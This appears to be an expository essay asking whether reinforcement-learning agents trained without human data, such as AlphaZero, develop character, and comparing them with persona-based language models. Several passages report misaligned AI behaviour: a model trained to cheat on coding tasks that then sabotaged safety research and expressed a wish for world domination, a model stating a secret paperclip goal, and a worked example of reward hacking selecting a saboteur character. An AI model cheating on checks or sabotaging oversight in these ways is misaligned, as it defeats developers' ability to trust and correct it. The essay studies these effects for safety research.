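# Character structure in reinforcement-learning agents trained without human data

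## Personas in language models and agents that never saw human data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and training changes those weights.

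Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, get most of what they know from a first phase called pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights until it predicts well what comes next in a document. They use reinforcement learning only later, in a phase called post-training. From-scratch agents skip pretraining. They start from random weights and learn from reward alone, with no human demonstrations or text. The best known is AlphaZero, a program for board games that the London laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017.

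A language model learns the speech and behavior of many people and fictional characters from its training text, and the assistant that users talk to seems to be based largely on one of them. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it had no human behavior to imitate. It is an open question whether such an agent has anything that should be called character and, if so, whether people could interpret or adjust it.

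### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero learns a game by self-play, in which an agent trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its network takes in a board position $s$ and outputs a set of probabilities $p$, one for each legal move, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

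Before each move the program searches. It explores possible continuations as a branching tree, running 800 simulations per move during training in DeepMind's published set-up, and at each branching point it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average estimated result of the simulations that have gone through that move, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives it. $N(s)$ counts visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts tries of the move, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, while the second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. The search's final preferences $\pi$ come from how often it tried each move, and they are usually better than the network's first guess because the search looks ahead. The program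 picks moves for both sides according to $\pi$ until the game ends. A win counts as $z=1$, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

That result is the entire reward. Training changes the weights to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part pulls the network's estimate toward what actually happened, and the second pulls its move probabilities toward the preferences that the search arrived at. A better network then makes for a better search, which gives the network better targets, and the loop runs for millions of games.

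Nothing in this loop rewards a particular style of play. A reckless win and a cautious win both count as 1, and the training includes no human games to imitate. If AlphaZero turns out to favour certain kinds of position consistently, that preference must have come from the rules, the reward, the design of the network and search, and chance.

### The persona selection model

Human data is central to the account of language-model assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The paper starts with what a model needs in order to predict text. In one of its examples, a short story partly written by a pretrained model, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story well requires some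 representation of what Linda and David each want and believe. By training on a whole corpus of text, a network learns to simulate real people, fictional characters, and AI systems both real and invented. A character that a model has learned to simulate in this way is called a persona.

To get an assistant out of such a network, developers format a document as a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant" and let the network write the Assistant's lines. This works to some extent even before post-training. Post-training reinforces helpful and accurate lines and discourages harmful ones. The central claim of the persona selection model is that this process elicits and refines one character, the Assistant, which the network could already simulate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes the refinements as happening "roughly within the space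 of existing personas".

This yields a way of forecasting what a piece of training will do. Suppose that developers train a model to give answer $y$ to input $x$. On the persona selection model they should ask what sort of character would say $y$ in reply to $x$, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Anthropic gives a case from its own work. A Claude model that the company trained to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination. Those things have little to do with one another as skills, but a malicious person might do all of them. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the desire for world domination did not appear, presumably because cheating on request is no sign of malice. (There is also evidence from inside the networks, where the same internal patterns seem to represent traits of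 the Assistant and of characters in text.)

The characters a language model learns from its training text include villains. In one test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive of machines in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this answer. They think the network drew on the AI characters in its training text to supply a plausible secret for an AI character.

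They do not claim that personas explain everything an assistant does, and they describe a range of views on what else might be there. At one end is the shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. People who work on language models jokingly depict the network as this monster, with tentacles and a friendly mask. On this view, the Assistant is only the mask, and the network behind it has its own goals, possibly alien ones, and could in principle stop playing the Assistant. At the other end is what they call the operating system view, on which the network is a neutral simulation engine and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated characters.

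As a contrast to pretrained language models, Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained like AlphaZero, from random starting weights and without human demonstrations, have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. They say that because these networks had no pretraining to draw on, their agency is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like". By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. "Necessarily" is a strong word for a claim they make in passing, in a single sentence.

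The sentence runs together a claim about origin and a claim about kind. That AlphaZero's agency did not come from imitated characters is true by construction. That it is therefore alien or inscrutable, as a shoggoth is, does not follow. An agent might get all its dispositions from reward and still have a small number of them, steady enough for people to name and use in prediction. (A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that holds across situations and over time, whatever its origin.)

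Marks and colleagues describe a possible case of agency without a persona, the "router", which they place between the shoggoth and the operating system. It is a simple mechanism that post-training might create for choosing which persona to present, for instance whichever one keeps a user engaged. They expect its "goal" to be very predictable from the training that produced it, because a router would be crude. AlphaZero is not crude, so the comparison is limited, but it does suggest that agency without a persona can still be predictable.

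Researchers therefore need to test whether agents trained from scratch have character structure, meaning an organised set of dispositions that predicts behaviour in new situations. A persona is one kind of character structure. If AlphaZero and similar agents have another kind, the remark is right about where their agency came from but overstates its claim about what that agency is like.

### How much human data different systems use

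A fair test requires systems trained without human examples, and the word "Zero" in a system's name does not reliably indicate that it was trained this way.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million recorded positions, then improved through self-play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, also started by imitating human games. Both therefore began reinforcement learning with an imitation prior, a range of behaviour learned by predicting human data. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games in 2017, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

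Programs that started from human games did not always play like humans. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee was so unconventional that the expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it later proved a key to the win. Chess players have often called the play of AlphaZero, which learned without human games, "alien". Since both programs caused similar astonishment, astonishment is poor evidence of whether a program learned from human games.

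DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason about mathematics and code through reinforcement learning. Its reward came mostly from automatic checks on the final answer, and it had no human-written solutions to copy in that phase. Absolute Zero, a method from later the same year, removes human-written tasks as well. The model writes its own programming problems, and a code interpreter checks the answers. Both, however, start from a language model pretrained on human text. If the persona selection model is right, every character in that text was available to the language model before reinforcement learning began.

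Ranking systems by how much humans supervise their training can give a quite different order from ranking them by how much human data they saw. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) proposes five levels, L0 to L4, based on which parts of the learning process people still control, including the sources of rewards, tasks and environments. But it covers large reasoning models, which are usually language models pretrained on human text and then trained further. A model at the highest level could therefore still have the full range of human characters it learned in pretraining.

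*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) is harder to classify because it describes a network trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence, as a language model is, but from random weights and with no human text in the training sequences. Two networks learn together. A generator writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, a simulated machine runs them, and a learner tries to predict the output bytes. The generator earns reward when its output would push the learner's weights strongly along the line of their recent movement. In effect, this favours patterns that the learner has not mastered but that build on what it has shown it can learn. The team first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but this fails because adding random bytes makes any sequence harder to predict without giving the learner anything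 to learn.

The team used natural data only to choose settings such as the learning rate, by checking the learner's predictions on web text and DNA. Yet as they used more computing power for self-play, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and melodies that it had never trained on.

Cowsik and colleagues were not looking for personas, and it would be odd to find one in a network that had seen only the output of tiny programs. The case is useful because the learner was trained by prediction without learning from people, whereas in an ordinary language model the two always come together. Neither network is much like AlphaZero, though, because the learner only predicts and the generator acts only by writing programs.

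| System | Starting point | Human examples in training | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016), AlphaStar (2019) | Imitation of human games | Game records | Game, reward |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero (2017) | Random weights | None | Rules, reward |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Pretrained language model | Human text, but no written solutions in the reinforcement-learning phase | Problems, answer checks |
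| Absolute Zero (2025) | Pretrained language model | Human text, but no written tasks or solutions in the reinforcement-learning phase | Code interpreter, reward |
| Cowsik and colleagues (2026) | Random weights | None, apart from natural data for choosing settings | Programming language, reward |

Even agents trained without human examples depend on human choices. AlphaZero received the rules of each game as a perfect simulator, and people chose winning as its goal. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to play without knowing the rules in advance, but it still practised in games people had built, with scores they had chosen. Cowsik and colleagues settled on their reward after trying several candidates at small scale. Such choices affect an agent's behaviour, sometimes greatly, but they do not show it how a person would behave in its place.

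### Ineffable Intelligence

For years this was mostly a question about games. It became more pressing when David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and was central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was founded in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) ever in Europe. In September it hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

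The plan is to apply AlphaZero's approach well beyond games. Silver holds that human knowledge constrains language models, and in April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, another leading figure in reinforcement learning, published a paper calling for an "Era of Experience". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* summarises the idea as agents that learn from their own experience and go on adapting over months or years. Kahn explains part of the appeal with AlphaGo's famous move, which human raters of the kind who give feedback on language models might well have marked down as a blunder. The UK government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), which invested alongside the British Business Bank, describes the goal as agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, promises "No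 pre-training. No imitation" and an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". People would still have a large say in what the agent becomes, because they would have to build that world.

These are the words of investors, and little other information is available. Stanciuc (2026) reported in June, in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, that the company has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing, but it does not seem to have published any technical work. FutureSearch's forecasting page *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) lists no papers and gives a median estimate of November 2027 for a first paper, benchmark result or demonstration. Ineffable is a reason to care about the character of from-scratch agents, but it has not yet provided any evidence about what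 that character would be.

The question also has some relevance to developers of ordinary language models. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to keep growing, and they think that enough of it could create agency that does not come from any persona. They did not find that personas became less useful for understanding assistants during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether that will last.

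An agent that imitated no one may not have anything like a persona. Without one, it could not imitate HAL 9000 or the paperclip maximiser, which it has never encountered. But people would also lose some ways to understand and shape its behaviour. Marks and colleagues regard personas as an especially manageable part of a language model, because people can reason about them with ordinary psychology, shape them by adding text to the training data, and look for their traits inside the network. Each of these gives people a handle, meaning an input, training choice or internal variable that changes an agent's conduct in a predictable way that they can name. AlphaZero's training loop contains no text, so people cannot shape its character by adding training text.

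## Why imitation produces many characters and reward produces one policy

AlphaZero's network does not benefit in training from representing who is acting. A network that predicts human data almost has to represent this, because different people act differently in the same situation.

### Predicting an unknown author

Suppose that a model has to predict the next action $a$ in a record of someone's behaviour. Call the record so far the history, $h$, and let $c$ stand for the character whose actions it contains. The record may not name the character, so the model has to work from probabilities:

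$$p(a\mid h)=\sum_c p(c\mid h)\,p(a\mid c,h)$$

The prediction is an average of what each possible character would do next, weighted by how likely that character is to be the one acting, given the history. After each new action, characters who were likely to take it gain weight and the others lose weight.

If a chess player is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and novices make a serious mistake on 20% of their moves and experts on 2%, the best estimate of the chance of a mistake on the first move is 11%. If that move is a mistake, the probability that the player is a novice rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and the estimate for the next move rises to about 18%. A model that ignored the history would keep predicting 11% and be less accurate. Over millions of games, training by prediction therefore favours any internal computation that tracks the player's strength.

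Marks and colleagues likewise treat training examples as evidence about the Assistant. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also started stating that the United States has 38 states. The two answers have little in common except that a nineteenth-century writer might give both.

The equation describes what an ideal predictor would output but doesn't specify how a real network computes it. A network could approximate this output without a separate internal variable for $c$, so determining whether it has one requires experiments.

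### Maximising a return

A reward learner has a different objective. Let $R$ be the return, meaning the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the task, such as a game. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

This formula does not contain $c$, and in many tasks the solution does not either. If the current state $s$ contains everything relevant to the future, then some optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest value of $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return after action $a$ if all later play is optimal. This choice does not depend on how the agent reached the state or what sort of player it has been until then.

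Chess is such a task. As Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, point out, a chess position is a complete state in this sense once its description includes whose turn it is and a few facts about castling, pawn captures and repeated positions. (AlphaZero's network does receive several earlier positions along with the current one, but it needs them for rules such as the one on repetition.)

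This argument shows only that reward in a game like chess, unlike prediction, does not make a character variable useful. AlphaZero's network might still contain something like one by accident, since trained networks represent many things that their objective never strictly required.

The contrast also suggests a test for character, which links a person's past conduct to their future conduct in ways the situation does not explain. Someone who has played recklessly for ten moves will probably keep doing so, even from a position that a cautious player could also have reached. So if past moves help predict the next one when the position is already known, something about the player may be persisting.

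### Chess networks that imitate people

Maia is a family of chess networks built to predict the move a human would play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) started from AlphaZero's network design but replaced the self-play games with human games from Lichess, a free chess site. Lichess rates each player's strength with a number that averages about 1500. The researchers trained nine networks, each on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900.

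Each network was best at predicting players close to its own band. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8% of moves predicted correctly, on players rated in the 1200s, and the 1900 network peaked at 52.9% on its own band. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Its strongest version reached 46%. No version was specific to a particular level of human skill, and one matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

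The Maia team also tested earlier, weaker versions of Leela, saved partway through training. The weakest version they report never matched more than 26.3% of human moves, because a weak self-play network mostly makes different mistakes from human beginners. Maia's own accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when the team let it explore even a few continuations before choosing a move, as AlphaZero does.

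Monroe and colleagues used the same design for both networks, so design does not explain why they differ. They trained one on human games to make Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves on a standard test set. The other learned from Leela's self-play games and became a stronger engine, which helped Leela win tournaments against Stockfish, the usual champion among chess programs. For Maia-3, the team attached both players' ratings to the description of every square. Self-play games from one mature stage of training come from essentially one kind of player, so a network that learns from them has no comparable differences between players to account for.

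Knowing the earlier moves also helps predict a human player's next move. Giving Maia the previous 12 moves (six by each player) raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from adding seven earlier positions and no significant further gain from adding more. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports the largest effect, a rise in accuracy from 47.61% to 52.85% when a small network also receives the last 20 moves. He attributes it partly to players revealing their style and favourite openings.

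That figure probably overstates how much the history helps. Without it, Otter scored well below an earlier Maia network that had the same kind of information, so some of the gain may only make up for a weak starting point. Past moves also help prediction for reasons other than character. People often follow through on a plan or react to their opponent's last move, and a predictor can use both patterns without knowing anything about the player's temperament.

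### An estimate of skill inside a network

Evidence from inside a network is more direct. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the written records of 16 million Lichess games. The models learned only to predict the next character in strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

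Karvonen then looked for an estimate of the player's skill in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a network of the same size with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so almost any processing of the text preserves some of the signal, but training the network added a good deal.

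A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To check this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added the difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly the strength of a 1300-rated player.

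| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

(The figures are win rates for the larger model, with a draw counting as half a win.)

The second row shows that the model played far worse than usual after 20 random moves. The strangeness of the positions might explain some of the drop, but adding the skill vector recovered about half of it, so the model must still have had much of its ability. Karvonen suggests that the model was continuing the game as a player who makes random-looking moves would. Consistent with this, his probe classified 99.4% of such games as the work of weak players. This is the novice-and-expert calculation again, except that here the model's own play got worse because of what it had inferred.

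AlphaZero's objective would give it no reason to play poorly just because earlier moves in the game were poor, although a strange position might confuse it.

Karvonen's experiment shows that a network trained only to predict can learn a variable for who is acting without any labels, and that this variable affects what the network does. The variable here is skill, a single scale from weak to strong, which is only a minimal form of character.

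### One network, many players

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. It can therefore imitate a beginner or an expert in the same position with the same weights. When it imitates a beginner, the network might lose access to what it has learned about chess, or it might have the same information and use it differently.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. The study kept each position fixed and changed only the rating, across 11 settings. It used linear probes to check whether the network's activations encoded 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point between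 ratings. At a low rating, the network still represented the threat but usually did not respond to it.

The team then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's activations into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low partly because they kept only positions where the low-rated prediction was a blunder, but this selection less easily explains the recovery. Last layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% when applied to activations from the lowest. The network's activations when imitating a beginner must have contained most of the information needed to choose a better move.

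The study covers concepts that a program can check from the current board position, and long plans might behave differently. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way. But in chess, at least, the many players inside one network seem to share most of its knowledge and differ largely in how that knowledge affects the move. Modeling $p(a\mid c,h)$ therefore does not require a separate network for every $c$.

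Maia-2 receives $c$ as a recorded rating, whereas Karvonen's models had to infer it. In both cases, $c$ comes from differences between the people in the data.

### What reward does to an imitation prior

Post-training applies reward to a network that has already learned to imitate many characters. Developers usually discourage the network from moving too far from where it started, by means of a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the new one and $x$ a whole episode, such as a complete answer, the objective becomes

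$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and a small one lets it go after reward. (Researchers have used the same kind of penalty to keep agents for the board game Diplomacy close to human play.)

This objective has an exact solution. Define

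$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a case of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior belief, the reward acts as evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated belief. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof of the same result for an agent's whole trajectories.

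Now let the original model be a mixture of characters, with character $c$ having weight $p(c)$. After training, the character's weight is

$$p^*(c)\;\propto\;p(c)\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over the episodes that the character would produce. Reward multiplies the weights that imitation has supplied.

Suppose three characters, one careful, one reckless and one malicious, have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A badly designed task always gives them returns of 0, 1 and 2, perhaps because the checker can be fooled and the malicious character is the most willing to fool it. At $\beta=1$, the weights are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescaled to sum to 1. Each episode also includes a later moment that does not affect the return, when the characters would commit an act of sabotage with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.9.

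| | Careful | Reckless | Malicious | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7% |
| β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 13% |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 23% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 50% |
| β = 0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 83% |

The malicious character is rare at first but becomes dominant. Sabotage becomes much more common, although nothing rewarded it, because the characters who do well on the task are also the ones who would commit sabotage. The invented numbers show the same pattern as Anthropic's cheating experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began committing sabotage.

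The formula also favours erratic characters because it averages $e^{R/\beta}$ rather than $R$. If one character always gets a return of 1 and another gets 0 or 2 with equal chance, their average returns are the same, but at $\beta=0.5$ training multiplies the erratic character's weight by nearly four times as much as the steady one's.

Training also changes each character by making its high-return episodes more common and the rest rarer. With a strong penalty this effect is small, and it makes sense to say that training selects a character. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the episodes with the highest return remain, and the malicious character is reduced to whichever of its habits produced the highest return.

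Without a penalty, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-reward sequence, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite losses of variety and fluency after reward training in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They add that the problem would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since people seldom want a model that can produce only one text.

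A flat prohibition works differently from a graded reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. Ideally, training removes every sequence that contains a curse and leaves the others in their original proportions, so a character's new weight depends on its old weight and on how often it swears. A malicious character that never swears would therefore gain weight slightly.

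### How far the formula can be trusted

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the Bayesian result in the formula only as it converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping early, when the model has moved a certain distance. Common training methods also limit how far the model moves at each step. A model trained without an explicit penalty may therefore still be fairly close to the characters it started with.

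Korbak and colleagues list other weaknesses. The network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights. Their account does not explain some regularities that researchers have measured during training, and it gives little help with practical choices such as the size of $\beta$. The reward usually comes from a trained model of what people prefer, which the language model can learn to exploit.

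The formula also assumes that the model alone determines the whole episode, which is true when a model writes a text by itself but may not be when an agent acts in a world. If dice or another player also affect what happens, applying the formula to whole episodes would make lucky throws more probable, which no policy can do.

A character with a prior weight of exactly zero still has a weight of zero after training, whatever the reward. In this sense, an agent that never imitated anyone has no villains for reward to select.

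Strictly speaking, though, a random policy gives everything some weight. An untrained agent that chooses among all legal moves has a tiny chance of producing any sequence of moves, including the one a malicious player would choose, so it could be described mathematically as a mixture of every possible player. But it lacks a connection between one act and another. If its choices in different situations are independent, making cheating more likely in one place does not change the chance of sabotage in another. In the example above, that chance would have stayed at 7% in every row.

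A real network's choices are never fully independent, because the same weights produce all of them. Training in one position also changes behaviour in other positions that the network processes similarly, so habits can spread through an agent trained from scratch. But there is no particular reason for them to spread in the human pattern, where people who cheat also sabotage.

### Ties, random moves and other players

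Chess positions often have many equally good moves. AlphaZero's reward is the same for every win, so any move that preserves a certain win is as good as any other. Monroe and colleagues give positions with several best moves as one reason why no network could predict Leela's choices perfectly. The objective does not determine which of the tied moves an agent should choose. With a KL penalty, the choice depends on the original model. Two characters with identical returns keep the ratio of weights they had in that model, so a courteous assistant and a curt one that are equally accurate remain as common relative to each other as they were in the human data. Without an imitation prior, the choice depends on chance, the design of the network and the details of the search.

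Ties in reward can lead different runs of the same training to produce agents with different preferences, but they don't make it useful for a single agent to contain several characters. If an agent opens some games aggressively and others quietly, the position on the board already reflects that choice, so the agent can continue well without a separate record of it.

In some games an optimal agent has to act at random. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, a player with any predictable habit will lose to an opponent who notices it, so the only safe strategy is to choose randomly, giving each option a one-in-three chance. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. An observer who sees only one round cannot distinguish a player using it from someone picked at random from a population split equally between people who always play rock, people who always play paper and people who always play scissors.

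In the second round, a member of the population who played rock in the first will certainly play rock again, whereas the mixed strategy still plays it with probability one third. Character shows in the link between past and future actions, and under the mixed strategy there is no such link. Against a capable opponent in such a game, reward discourages a readable character, because the opponent can exploit any lasting pattern.

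Other players pose a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose that an agent meets opponents of several types, $k$, and cannot see which type it is facing. Its best action is then one that maximises

$$\sum_k p(k\mid h)\,Q(h,a,k)$$

where $Q(h,a,k)$ is the expected return from action $a$ against an opponent of type $k$. The term $p(k\mid h)$ does the same work as $p(c\mid h)$ in the formula for prediction. This time the reward does call for a variable that represents a character, though the character belongs to someone else.

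An agent can benefit a lot from remembering how its opponent played. Suppose half of its opponents always play rock and the other half always play paper, and that a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. If the agent never learns which type it faces, it does best by always playing paper, which averages 0.5 per round. If it remembers the opponent's first move, it wins every round after that.

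AlphaZero would have gained little from learning a range of characters. It always trained against its own current network, and in chess, where nothing is hidden, a move that is best against perfect play is safe against any opponent. An agent might well learn a range of characters from reward alone if it trains with a varied population, in games with hidden information, or alongside partners whose habits it has to accommodate.

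An agent trained on reward can learn to model other players, but it is less clear whether it could also act as one of them. In self-play, the same weights often control every player, so what the network learns about others' behaviour could overlap with its own. Some designers deliberately train a policy as a family of behaviours. But an ordinary reward learner uses its model of another player to respond to that player, and the objective doesn't require it to take over the role.

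The range of characters would also be different, because it would come from the players in the training population. It would not include a fictional character like HAL 9000, but it could include a player who bluffs or betrays a partner, if doing so had earned reward in the games the agent played.

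## Stable dispositions in agents that imitate no one

AlphaZero is not rewarded for keeping track of a character, but it might still act in characteristic ways. Researchers can give a chat assistant a personality questionnaire, but for a chess program they need tests that work without language. Four such tests cover most of what people mean by having a character.

An agent passes the consistency test if it acts in its own typical way at different times and in different situations. It passes the prediction test if someone who has watched its past behaviour can predict its new behaviour better than someone who knows only the situation. It passes the internal cause test if something inside it produces the tendency, so that altering this changes its behaviour, as happened when Karvonen changed a chess model's estimate of skill. It passes the recognisability test if people can notice the tendency,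 name it and agree on when it is present.

An agent could pass some of these tests and fail others. It might have a steady habit that no human word fits, or a "style" that everyone describes the same way but that predicts nothing. Consistency and prediction are the easiest to check because they require only a record of what the agent did.

### Repeatability

Biologists who study personality in animals cannot use questionnaires either. They observe several individuals several times each and split the variance in behaviour (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part between individuals and a part within them. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, a review of the field's terms, gives the usual measure, called repeatability:

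$$R=\frac{\text{variance between individuals}}{\text{variance between individuals}+\text{variance within individuals}}$$

Suppose a researcher scores the boldness of fish on several days. If the variance between fish is 0.04 and the variance within each fish from day to day is 0.06, then $R = 0.04/0.10 = 0.4$. Differences between fish account for 40% of the variation, and day-to-day changes within each fish account for the rest.

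*The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) combined a large number of animal studies. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, a study of wild crickets, reports their average repeatability as 0.37 and uses it for comparison. The crickets' shyness had a variance of 0.30 between individuals and 0.90 within them, so its repeatability, the share of the total variance that lies between individuals, was 0.25. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, an elephant's identity accounted for 14% of the variation in aggression and the particular social occasion for 27%.

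These numbers set a modest standard. As Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021) point out in *Understanding the unexplained*, an average below 0.5 means that most variation typically lies within individuals. An artificial agent therefore doesn't have to be rigid to be as consistent as an animal that biologists would credit with a personality. (They do not all agree on what that involves. *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* found discrepancies among 430 researchers over how to define animal personality and how to interpret repeatability.)

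### What counts as an individual

Using the measure on trained agents requires deciding what counts as an individual. Copies of a network share all their weights, so they cannot differ in disposition. The natural choice is to count each training run as an individual and start each from a different random seed. A seed is a number that determines every pseudorandom choice a program makes, including the network's initial weights.

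*GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training simulated robots, reports that five runs of a hovering task with the same random seed produced networks with identical weights. When the seed varied across five runs, no two networks were identical, and the standard deviation of their final returns was about 7% of the mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, directly compares the learning curves of 30 agents in a maze with the records of ten laboratory rats.

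Repeatability can't be calculated for a single trained network because it depends on variance between individuals. Researchers need to compare several separately trained AlphaZero networks, just as a study of crickets needs to compare several crickets.

The measure also works differently for networks. Animals learn, age and get hungry, so it is informative to find that a cricket is as shy in August as it was in June. A finished network has fixed weights and will respond to the same input in the same way next year. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 animal studies, distinguishes repeatability on the same task at different times from repeatability across different tasks that measure the same ability. Only the comparison across tasks is informative for a finished network.

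Repeatability also misses any disposition that all individuals share. If every run of a chess program guards its queen carefully, the variance between runs is zero and so is $R$, although the habit is steady and helps to predict play. This matters a good deal for agents trained from scratch, since the game and the reward push every run toward the same habits.

Few studies report the data that biologists would want. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) complain that work on reinforcement learning usually presents only the best or average agent and treats differences between runs as noise. When researchers do publish these differences, they mostly report differences in scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Henderson and colleagues (2018) on simulated robots in which changing only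 the random seed produced learning curves that did not overlap.

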